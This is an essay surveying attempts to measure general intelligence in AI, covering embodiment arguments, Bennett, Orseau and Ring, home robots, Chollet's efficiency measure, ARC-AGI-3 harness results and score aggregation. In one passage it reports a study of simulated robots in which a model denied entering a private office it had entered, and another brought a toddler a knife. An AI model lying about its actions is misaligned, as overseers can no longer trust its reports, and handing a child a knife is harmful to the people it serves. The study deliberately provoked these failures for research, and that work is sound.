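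The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain evolved over about a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.

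Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a research programme on a similar argument. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He therefore built robots without a central model of the world. Simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, connected their sensors almost directly to their motors. Bennett (2023) quotes him in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* as saying, "The best model of the world is the world itself." For example, a robot doesn't need to store a chair's exact position if it can look at the chair again.

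If Brooks and Moravec are right, a test of puzzles or office work leaves out most of what animals use their brains for. But the time a skill took to evolve is weak evidence of how hard it is. Algebra may have appeared late because most animals had no use for it, not because it depended on the harder skills. Computers also learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs without first acquiring an insect's ability to walk.

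Physical skills differ greatly in difficulty, too. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, ranks folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots, harder than a backflip. A likely reason is that a robot doing a backflip only has to control its own body, which its engineers know in detail, while a towel changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

Moravec's paradox is a good reason to include physical tasks in a general measure, but it isn't evidence that physical skill and reasoning belong on one scale. Bodily tests load only weakly on the general factor in people, which is evidence against a single scale.

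### Bennett's objection to scoring software

Bennett argues that software has no objective level of intelligence because its success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it, and f₃ is the body and surroundings in which it pursues its goals. A change to any of the three can change the result. The same chess program may win on a fast computer but run out of time on a slow one.

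Bennett calls the separation of software from the rest "computational dualism". The name refers to René Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind interacts with the body through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett compares the interpreter to that gland. He starts from Leike and Hutter's work on how an agent's score depends on the reference machine. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he compares an agent that runs on one machine while the tester uses another to someone who acts in one reality but whose success is decided in another.

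Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, someone who works out a sum with pen and paper does part of their thinking on the paper. Bennett therefore describes tasks rather than agents, and a task includes the body and tools used to complete it. One solution is more general than another if it completes all the tasks the other does and some more.

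Bennett recommends choosing the "weakest" rule that fits everything a system has learned so far, meaning the one that restricts behaviour least. Someone who has watched three repairs of broken table legs could infer the rule "glue the broken leg" or the rule "glue the broken leg if it belongs to a table". The first is weaker, and it also works for chairs. Bennett proves that the weakest rule has the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely.

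A system's body limits which rules it can choose from. A sorting machine whose camera doesn't register colour cannot represent the rule "keep the red ones", however good it is at choosing between rules. Bennett calls the body a bottleneck on intelligence in this sense. He also notes that extra intelligence is sometimes useless. For example, making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving.

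Bennett is right that a success rate belongs to a whole system. But a tester can compare two programs by running them on the same hardware in the same surroundings, as a farmer can compare two kinds of seed in the same soil. The result holds only for those conditions, but that doesn't make it subjective.

His own results also hold only for a particular body, and only if every task that body can represent gets the same weight. He defends equal weights by arguing that any others would imply that the environment prefers some goals, but a designer who uses equal weights has still chosen a weighting. He also compares solutions by the tasks they complete, and this method can't rank a plumber against a chess program because each can do things the other can't.

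Including the hardware may not be enough either. In *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett argues that physics interprets hardware just as hardware interprets software, and that nobody can know where this series of layers ends. Anyone designing a measure then has to choose which layers to include.

### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and make the agent part of its environment. They object that Legg and Hutter's agents are immortal and compute outside the world they act on. AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest, would compute forever and never act. An agent that ignores the possibility of its memory being altered may also take serious risks.

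Orseau and Ring remove the separation between agent and environment in stages. They first limit the time and memory an agent can use for each action, an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can rewrite both. After this change, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

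Finally, they have the environment run the agent's code as well, as the physical world runs a brain or a computer chip. The value of an agent after t − 1 steps is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the state of the agent at step t, and the sum covers every state it could be in. The environment determines the probability ρ of each state. The function u gives the value of the history so far, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. A designer chooses only the starting program, up to a maximum length, and the environment determines everything afterwards.

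One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and u is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. If three steps count equally and the heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each, the agent's value is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. An agent that halves the risk by dodging gliders has a value of about 0.90.

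But an agent that halves the risk by sitting behind a wall of cells also has a value of 0.90. Survival is therefore a poor choice for u if the aim is to measure intelligence, because the score reflects protection as well as thinking. Legg and Hutter similarly note that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or the number of offspring were the standard.

Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once the two interact, and they leave open which part of the whole computation is the agent. Their formula can therefore score a starting program in a given world without establishing which part of the later computation the score applies to.

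### When tools are the limit

A different argument is that tools, experiments and resources limit achievement more than thinking does. Bronze Age smiths couldn't produce steel because they lacked hot enough furnaces, suitable ore and the trade networks to supply them, not intelligence. Max Planck could not have helped found quantum theory in a Stone Age tribe, even with the same brain. People use existing tools to build better ones, and this takes time and materials however clever they are. A doctor can't undo one cancer treatment to see how the same patient would have responded to another, and simulating a human body in enough detail to replace the experiment takes far too much computation.

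Proponents of this argument add that the world already has billions of human minds, many of them underemployed. If a lack of minds were holding back progress, they say, employers would be competing for them.

Defenders of intelligence have a reply to each point:

- Artificial minds could differ from extra people, because companies could copy them, run them faster and coordinate them better.
- Technique matters as well as tools. An experienced hunter-gatherer can enter a forest with nothing and come back with clothes, weapons and food, while most city dwellers can't.
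- Experiments in the real world cost money, but companies already pay for AI systems that learn from the behaviour of real users.
- Physical limits exist, such as the speed of a chemical reaction, but most current methods are far from them.
- The argument proves too much. A vehicle's speed is only one influence on the length of a journey, yet aircraft cut the Atlantic crossing from days to hours.

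The two sides disagree about how many experiments better thinking can replace. Suppose a project needs two months of thinking and ten months of experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over ten months. But if better thinking also makes half the experiments unnecessary, it takes about five. Thought can probably replace almost all experiments in pure mathematics, but far fewer in drug trials.

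Even if the replies succeed, achievements are a poor measure of intelligence when people or machines have different tools. Planck's achievements, for example, would depend heavily on the century he was born in.

### Dividing the credit

One response to these arguments is that a measure should separate thinking from equipment. Testers already do this with people. If someone does badly on a written test without her glasses, she can put them on and try again. Some definitions of AGI avoid much of the problem by covering only cognitive tasks, but they still need a standard way for the system to receive questions and give answers.

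Another way is to compare controllers in the same body. The next table shows the success rates for finding an object in one of eight places with one guess, if the two agents can swap sensors.

| | One-bit sensor | Full sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 25% | 100% |
| Careless reasoner | 15% | 60% |

Here we can divide the credit for success between reasoning and sensing, but only as ratios. Perfect reasoning multiplies the success rate by about 1.67 with either sensor, and the better sensor multiplies it by 4 with either reasoner. In percentage points, the gain from perfect reasoning depends on the sensor, at 10 points with the poor one and 40 with the good one.

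In other cases, no such division works. A robot that has to pick up fruit, for example, might use one of two controllers. The first calculates exactly where each finger should go, while the second closes the hand until it meets resistance. A rigid hand follows the first controller's calculations precisely but tends to knock the fruit away under the second. A soft rubber hand bends around the fruit, which helps the second controller but makes the first one's calculations inaccurate.

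| | Rigid hand | Soft hand |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating controller | 90% | 60% |
| Closing controller | 30% | 80% |

The calculating controller scores 60 points higher than the other controller with the rigid hand and 20 points lower with the soft one. Neither controller is better regardless of the hand, because the soft hand replaces some of the calculation. If a tester averaged the results, the calculating controller would lead only if the rigid hand counted for more than a quarter of the average. Testing both controllers with the same body compares them fairly for that body, but a different body may reverse the ranking.

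A more ambitious reply is that a capable mind can acquire or direct whatever equipment it needs, as an architect can get a house built without laying bricks. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's measure applies here too, because a test that let participants do this would also measure wealth unless they all had the same budget.

There is some evidence that AI models can direct a robot they weren't built for. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, researchers at Stanford and Caltech connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a kitchen the robot had never seen. The robot explored the room, collected bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk and juice. It later found pills in a drawer and handed them to a person.

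Astra chose what to do and where, using five ready-made skills such as grasping and opening a drawer, while a gaming laptop calculated the arm movements. The robot stood still whenever Astra was processing, and its finger motors overheated in longer sessions. The team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. It is hard to say how much of the robot's performance was due to Astra, because the engineers who wrote the five skills had already solved part of the problem.

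*Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a test in which a person carried out the model's instructions, so the body was clearly good enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, still made three mistakes from which it could not recover without help. The author estimates that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the task in an unfamiliar house. If serious mistakes occur at random, at an average of three every seven minutes, the chance of making none in that time is about 5%. A single trial can't give a reliable rate, but these failures were not due to weak motors or poor dexterity.

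Remote control tests the opposite combination, a human controlling a robot body. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports that a person off to the side steered Neo, a home robot from the company 1X, at its launch. Such a demonstration shows what the robot's body can do, but little about its software. If a person can tidy a room through a robot and an AI can't do it with the same robot, the motors are probably not the main reason the AI fails.

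### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Forecasts about home robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Some recent forecasts have instead been too pessimistic. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of household challenges ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

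A list of feats doesn't show how reliably robots can perform them in a new place. In 2026, Figure tested that reliability with Helix 2.5, the software that controls its humanoid robot. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which had supplied training data. It had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. Figure used one fixed version of the software for each task instead of adapting it to each home.

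Helix 2.5 completed 56% of whole tasks. A comparable model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. The test compared controllers, so the gain came from training and not from a better body. Figure reported these results itself, and no independent researchers have reviewed them. Even if they are accurate, a robot with a 56% chance of completing each task would finish all three only about 18% of the time, if success on one didn't affect the others.

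General-purpose models have also controlled robots in a test with a fixed body. Berliner Zeitung reports results from RoboCurve, a non-profit organisation, for models that used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 of 20, a gap that is unlikely to be luck. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

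These results illustrate that a model's score on digital tasks can be a poor guide to its performance on physical ones. Fable 5.1 was only two points behind Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ahead of it in software engineering, but it put the block in the bowl less than half as often. It failed most of the time at this task, which a toddler can do. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which Astra beat leading models built specifically to control robots. General training can therefore produce physical skill, though apparently not to the same degree in every model.

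Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared digital and physical performance more directly by putting five Claude models through six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

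The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't indicate how often such failures would happen in real homes. But faulty hardware can't explain the failures, because the robot was simulated. At least part of the models' difficulty was in working out what was around them, much as Brooks and Moravec would have expected.

### The coffee test

*The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. His point was that a person can work out how to use an unfamiliar machine. The prediction became a test in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients, and make a cup of coffee. No robot had yet passed, according to the undated description of a forecasting question on whether one will do so before 2029.

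Robots can make coffee. In March 2025, the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* announced one that could do so in a busy kitchen. Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, making an espresso. Memo filled the filter with ground coffee, pressed the coffee down, locked the filter into the machine, placed a cup and started brewing. This takes careful control of force, but it was a demonstration with no published success rate, and Memo started at the counter rather than at the front door.

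Robots have done most parts of the test separately. Figure's robot worked in unfamiliar homes, the robot that Astra directed searched an unfamiliar kitchen, and Memo operated an espresso machine. None of these demonstrations combined all the parts. A robot that usually manages each part could still fail most attempts at the complete test, as with whole freelance projects.

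## Measuring how fast a system learns instead of what it can do

A robot could pass the coffee test after practising in 10,000 kitchens or in none, and the result would not show which. For this reason, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected measures of what a system can do in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

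### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet says developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or supply more training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has seen along with a good response, then handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would be useless at another game until someone gave it data for that one too.

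One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things. In the case of a chess program, the engineers had those abilities. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

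### Chollet's formula

The formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope:

I = average of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is how much the tester values success. The sum covers every curriculum C (a sequence of training situations and feedback) that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that often fails to reach the level therefore gets a lower score.

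The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at level θ.

- Priors, P, are the fraction of S that the system's built-in knowledge supplies before training.
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information in the training data, measured against the length of S. Information that the system has already absorbed adds nothing, but information it has failed to absorb counts again each time it appears.
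- Generalization difficulty, G, is the fraction of S that is still missing after one combines the built-in knowledge with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes G as the fraction these explain, but his equation gives the fraction they don't.)

He illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so a very short program could answer "true" for anything above 0. The test point, −0.1, is labeled "true". The short program gets this wrong, while a longer one that copies the label of the nearest known point gets it right.

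If the shortest program also works on the test, G is zero and the task earns no credit. Legg and Hutter's question about the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 would earn no credit if "add 2" is the shortest rule that fits. They treat a preference for simple rules as central to intelligence. But Chollet thinks preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the simplest rule would discard. How often the extra information helps depends on the tasks, since the short program would have been right if the point at −0.1 had been false.

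### Ten examples or 10,000

Suppose learner A reaches 90% on a task after 10 examples, and learner B reaches 90% after 10,000. B then trains on a million more examples and reaches 95%. A test of final skill ranks B first, but a test of efficiency ranks A first, because A needed a thousandth as many examples to reach 90%.

Counting examples ignores priors, though. Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and A's engineers built in 90 of those bits, while B started with none. A gets the other 10 bits from its examples, and B gets all 100 from its examples. The simplest rule that fits the training examples supplies none of A's missing 10 bits and 60 of B's missing 100. The table shows the results at the 90% level.

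| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, if it absorbs information at once | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, if it needs everything ten times | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The formula doesn't count examples that contain nothing relevant. If most of B's 10,000 examples were like that, B scores four times as high as A. If B instead needed to receive every piece of information ten times before absorbing it, A would again score higher.

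For any learner that ends up with the shortest solution, P and E add up to at least about 1, because the information in that solution has to come from either built-in knowledge or data. Replacing data with built-in knowledge therefore doesn't shrink the denominator, and it limits the numerator, since G can't be more than 1 − P.

### What replaces the terms nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate P, E or G exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The program lengths also depend on the reference machine, although this matters less than it does in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Ten extra bits change a fraction of a 100-bit solution's length by about a tenth, but divide one of Legg and Hutter's weights by 1,024.

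The scope and the values ω are a different problem, because no calculation could supply them. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale and recommends human tasks as the scope. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. An experienced doctor who has stopped learning new skills still seems intelligent when she makes a difficult diagnosis.

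In practice, Chollet recommends holding most of the terms fixed instead of calculating them. If systems face the same tasks, aim for the same level of skill and start with similar priors, the one that needs the least experience is the most intelligent. He chose priors that people seem to be born with, such as expecting objects to persist and being able to handle small numbers.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

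Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, also want to measure learning. Their metric is how fast a system acquires new skills. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal for AI, which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't.

They regard this as close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark. Unlike Chollet's, their metric doesn't discount prior knowledge, so having such knowledge is an advantage. They expect the fastest learners to have already acquired broad knowledge from unlabelled data.

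Proponents of measuring learning speed argue that it provides a clear metric, because nobody has to test an endless list of skills. But learning speed is always measured on particular tasks, so the ranking of two systems can depend on which tasks are included and how the results are averaged. Suppose system X needs 1 hour to learn chess and 100 hours to learn plumbing, while system Y needs 20 hours for each. Y's average is 20 hours and X's is 50.5, so Y ranks first. If chess counts for more than about 81% of the average, X ranks first. Averaging speeds instead of times also puts X first, at 0.505 tasks per hour against 0.05. If the list includes a task that X can never learn, X's average time is infinite.

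Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify the weights. They admit that they haven't defined utility or said how to decide which tasks are important, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument. It doesn't affect whether researchers should aim for fast learners, but nobody can calculate an overall speed without it.

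They could reply that a tester needs only a sample of important tasks. A sample is enough if systems that learn some tasks quickly also tend to learn others quickly. Researchers would have to find this pattern, a positive manifold for learning speed, in data, as they did for test scores. Goldfeder and colleagues have some reason to doubt that researchers would find it, because they expect the best systems to specialize.

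### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test along with his definition. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved, so it still measures skill, but after a small, fixed amount of experience. Chollet suggested that a later version could instead measure how much feedback a test-taker needs before it answers reliably.

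The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and requires several steps of reasoning. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The top system in the 2024 competition, which continued training during the test, scored 53.5%. The winners in 2025 reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Reasoning models from large companies, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, also made rapid progress.

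The foundation suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, produced some of this skill through training data. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones.

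ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The score for a level depends on (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the player took. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

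*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the action count includes the moves that carry out a plan as well as the moves spent exploring. A player who explores for 2 moves and then takes an inefficient 18-move route gets the same score as one who explores for 10 and finishes in another 10.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Most people would solve fewer. The baseline for a level also comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

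At the release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game operates.

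OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people may one day say AGI arrived with about this model. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world situations.

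### Where the learner ends

The table shows ARC Prize's results for Astra at each setting of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
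| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed the history of the game instead of deleting the oldest part.

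Memory matters so much here because ARC-AGI-3 tests learning. A model's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it finds out about a game has to be in the record it carries from one move to the next. If the harness, which manages this record, deletes part of it, the system loses some of what it has learned.

The people who took the test kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison between models and people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, since they all use the same one. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

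Neither harness lets the model run its own code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that did, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize attributes the performance in that harness to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness designed for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the skill at the first game evidently came from the people who built the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The 99.95% figure is self-reported, and the foundation has shown that a harness can score 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

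A reasonable rule is to count memory as part of the learner if it works the same way for every task, and to exclude anything people wrote with these games in mind. Under this rule, the higher score is the better measurement of Astra.

### Time and computation

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can think for as long as it likes, because the game waits and the score counts only actions. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Chollet's formula also leaves out time, energy and computation, though he says a tester could add them.

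ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* deals with this by plotting each score against its cost. Astra's 99.9% run covered 55 games, so it cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed, and it estimates that a tester's brain used 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much as a person's pay before bonuses, or about 500,000 times as much as the electricity. Pay seems the fairer comparison, because OpenAI's prices have to cover much more than electricity.

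*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* builds time into the score by letting the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. Slow thinking then reduces the reward directly, so there is no need to divide the result by the resources used, the method Yudkowsky proposed for optimization.

Suppose a glass will hit the floor one second after it tips over. One agent always works out how to catch it but takes three seconds, while another takes 0.2 seconds and catches it 60% of the time. The slow agent would score 100% if time stopped while it decided, but in real time it scores 0. On a computer four times as fast, it decides in 0.75 seconds and scores 100% again. Splitting the work across several processors could have the same effect, and the paper shows that an agent's intelligence on this measure depends on how much it can process in parallel.

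Physics determines how fast a glass falls, but in an abstract game somebody has to choose how fast the environment changes, and that choice can decide which agent wins. The measure also scores a program together with its computer, which makes sense for judging a whole robot but less sense for comparing learning methods.

### Whether pretraining counts as experience

Astra's action counts and its ARC-AGI-3 score leave out everything it learned in pretraining, when a language model learns from text before anyone gives it a particular task. In Chollet's formula, whatever a system knows before it starts a task belongs to its priors, so the relevant part of Astra's pretraining would add to the denominator, as experience during the game does.

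People also start with years of experience, which may include video games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 try to make such knowledge useless by avoiding words, numbers, familiar objects and similarities to existing games. They also consider two of their own games too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

In 2019 Chollet recommended a stricter rule, that AI systems shouldn't take a test if they have more extensive priors than it assumes. This rule seems to exclude language models, although it is hard to say how much of their knowledge is relevant to a game without words.

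Knowledge is also hard to separate from the ability to learn. Someone who speaks Spanish and Italian will probably learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only English. We could say that she is better at learning languages, or that she already knew much of Portuguese. Chollet wants to discount knowledge about the world but not strategies for learning, which he considers part of intelligence. He concedes that the distinction is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. Pretraining can provide both. If a model has learned that unexplained objects in games are usually worth clicking on, it has learned a fact about games and a good way to explore them.

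Researchers comparing two programs can avoid this problem by giving both the same pretraining and then measuring how fast each learns, but they can't do this when comparing a program with a person.

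## Combining many abilities into one number

A test of learning speed, like a test of skill, gives a separate result for each task, and someone has to combine those results into one number, usually by taking the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). Suppose a specialist scores 100, 100 and 0 on three abilities, and an all-rounder scores 60 on each. The specialist has the higher arithmetic mean, 66.7 to 60, but the lower geometric mean, 0 to 60, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Choosing an average therefore means deciding whether two excellent abilities can make up for a missing one.

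### What the exponent controls

Both averages are special cases of the generalized mean, which raises each score s to a power p, averages the results and then undoes the power:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. The result approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity, and the highest score as p goes to infinity.

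The exponent sets how much a weak ability lowers the average. The last column of the table is for a system that scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another. It shows the rise in the average from a small improvement in the weaker ability, divided by the rise from an equal improvement in the stronger one.

| Exponent | Specialist (100, 100, 0) | All-rounder (60, 60, 60) | Value of improving the weaker ability |
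|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 66.7 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 60 | 2 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 60 | 16 |

The specialist scores higher only if the exponent is above about 0.79, and we can't tell from the idea of intelligence whether it should be. A high exponent makes sense for a company that uses a system only for the work it does well, since the system's weaknesses then matter little. A low exponent makes more sense for a kitchen robot, which can't make coffee if it can't grip anything, even if it can see and plan.

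Low exponents also make the result depend on where each scale starts. Suppose the specialist's zero comes from a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and the tester has corrected the scores for guessing. Without the correction, the specialist's 0 would be 25 and the all-rounder's 60 would be 70. Their geometric means would then be almost equal, at 63.0 and 63.2.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

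*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean to combine abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition on the grounds that human abilities aren't general.

To make AGI measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-known version of the hierarchy with the general factor at the top. They choose ten broad abilities, adapt human tests for each, and make each worth 10 points. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

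| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights determine the size of the gap. If only knowledge, retrieval and speed counted, GPT-5 would score 16 out of 30 and GPT-4 would score 15. These scores are also old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

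Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Weights also matter within each ability. In auditory processing, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, the quality of the system's voice 3, and recognising speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music 1 each. GPT-5 gets 4 points for transcription, 2 for its voice and none for the rest, so it scores 60%. If the five skills counted equally, it would score 33%.

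The theory doesn't settle which abilities to include either. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of it lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight. A system that averaged 80% on the cognitive abilities but couldn't move would score 40% on that measure, and 80% if movement were left out.

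*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach as partly stable. Someone who wants to declare that a system is or isn't AGI can't rewrite a theory that psychologists developed for other purposes, but can still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and the rule for combining scores.

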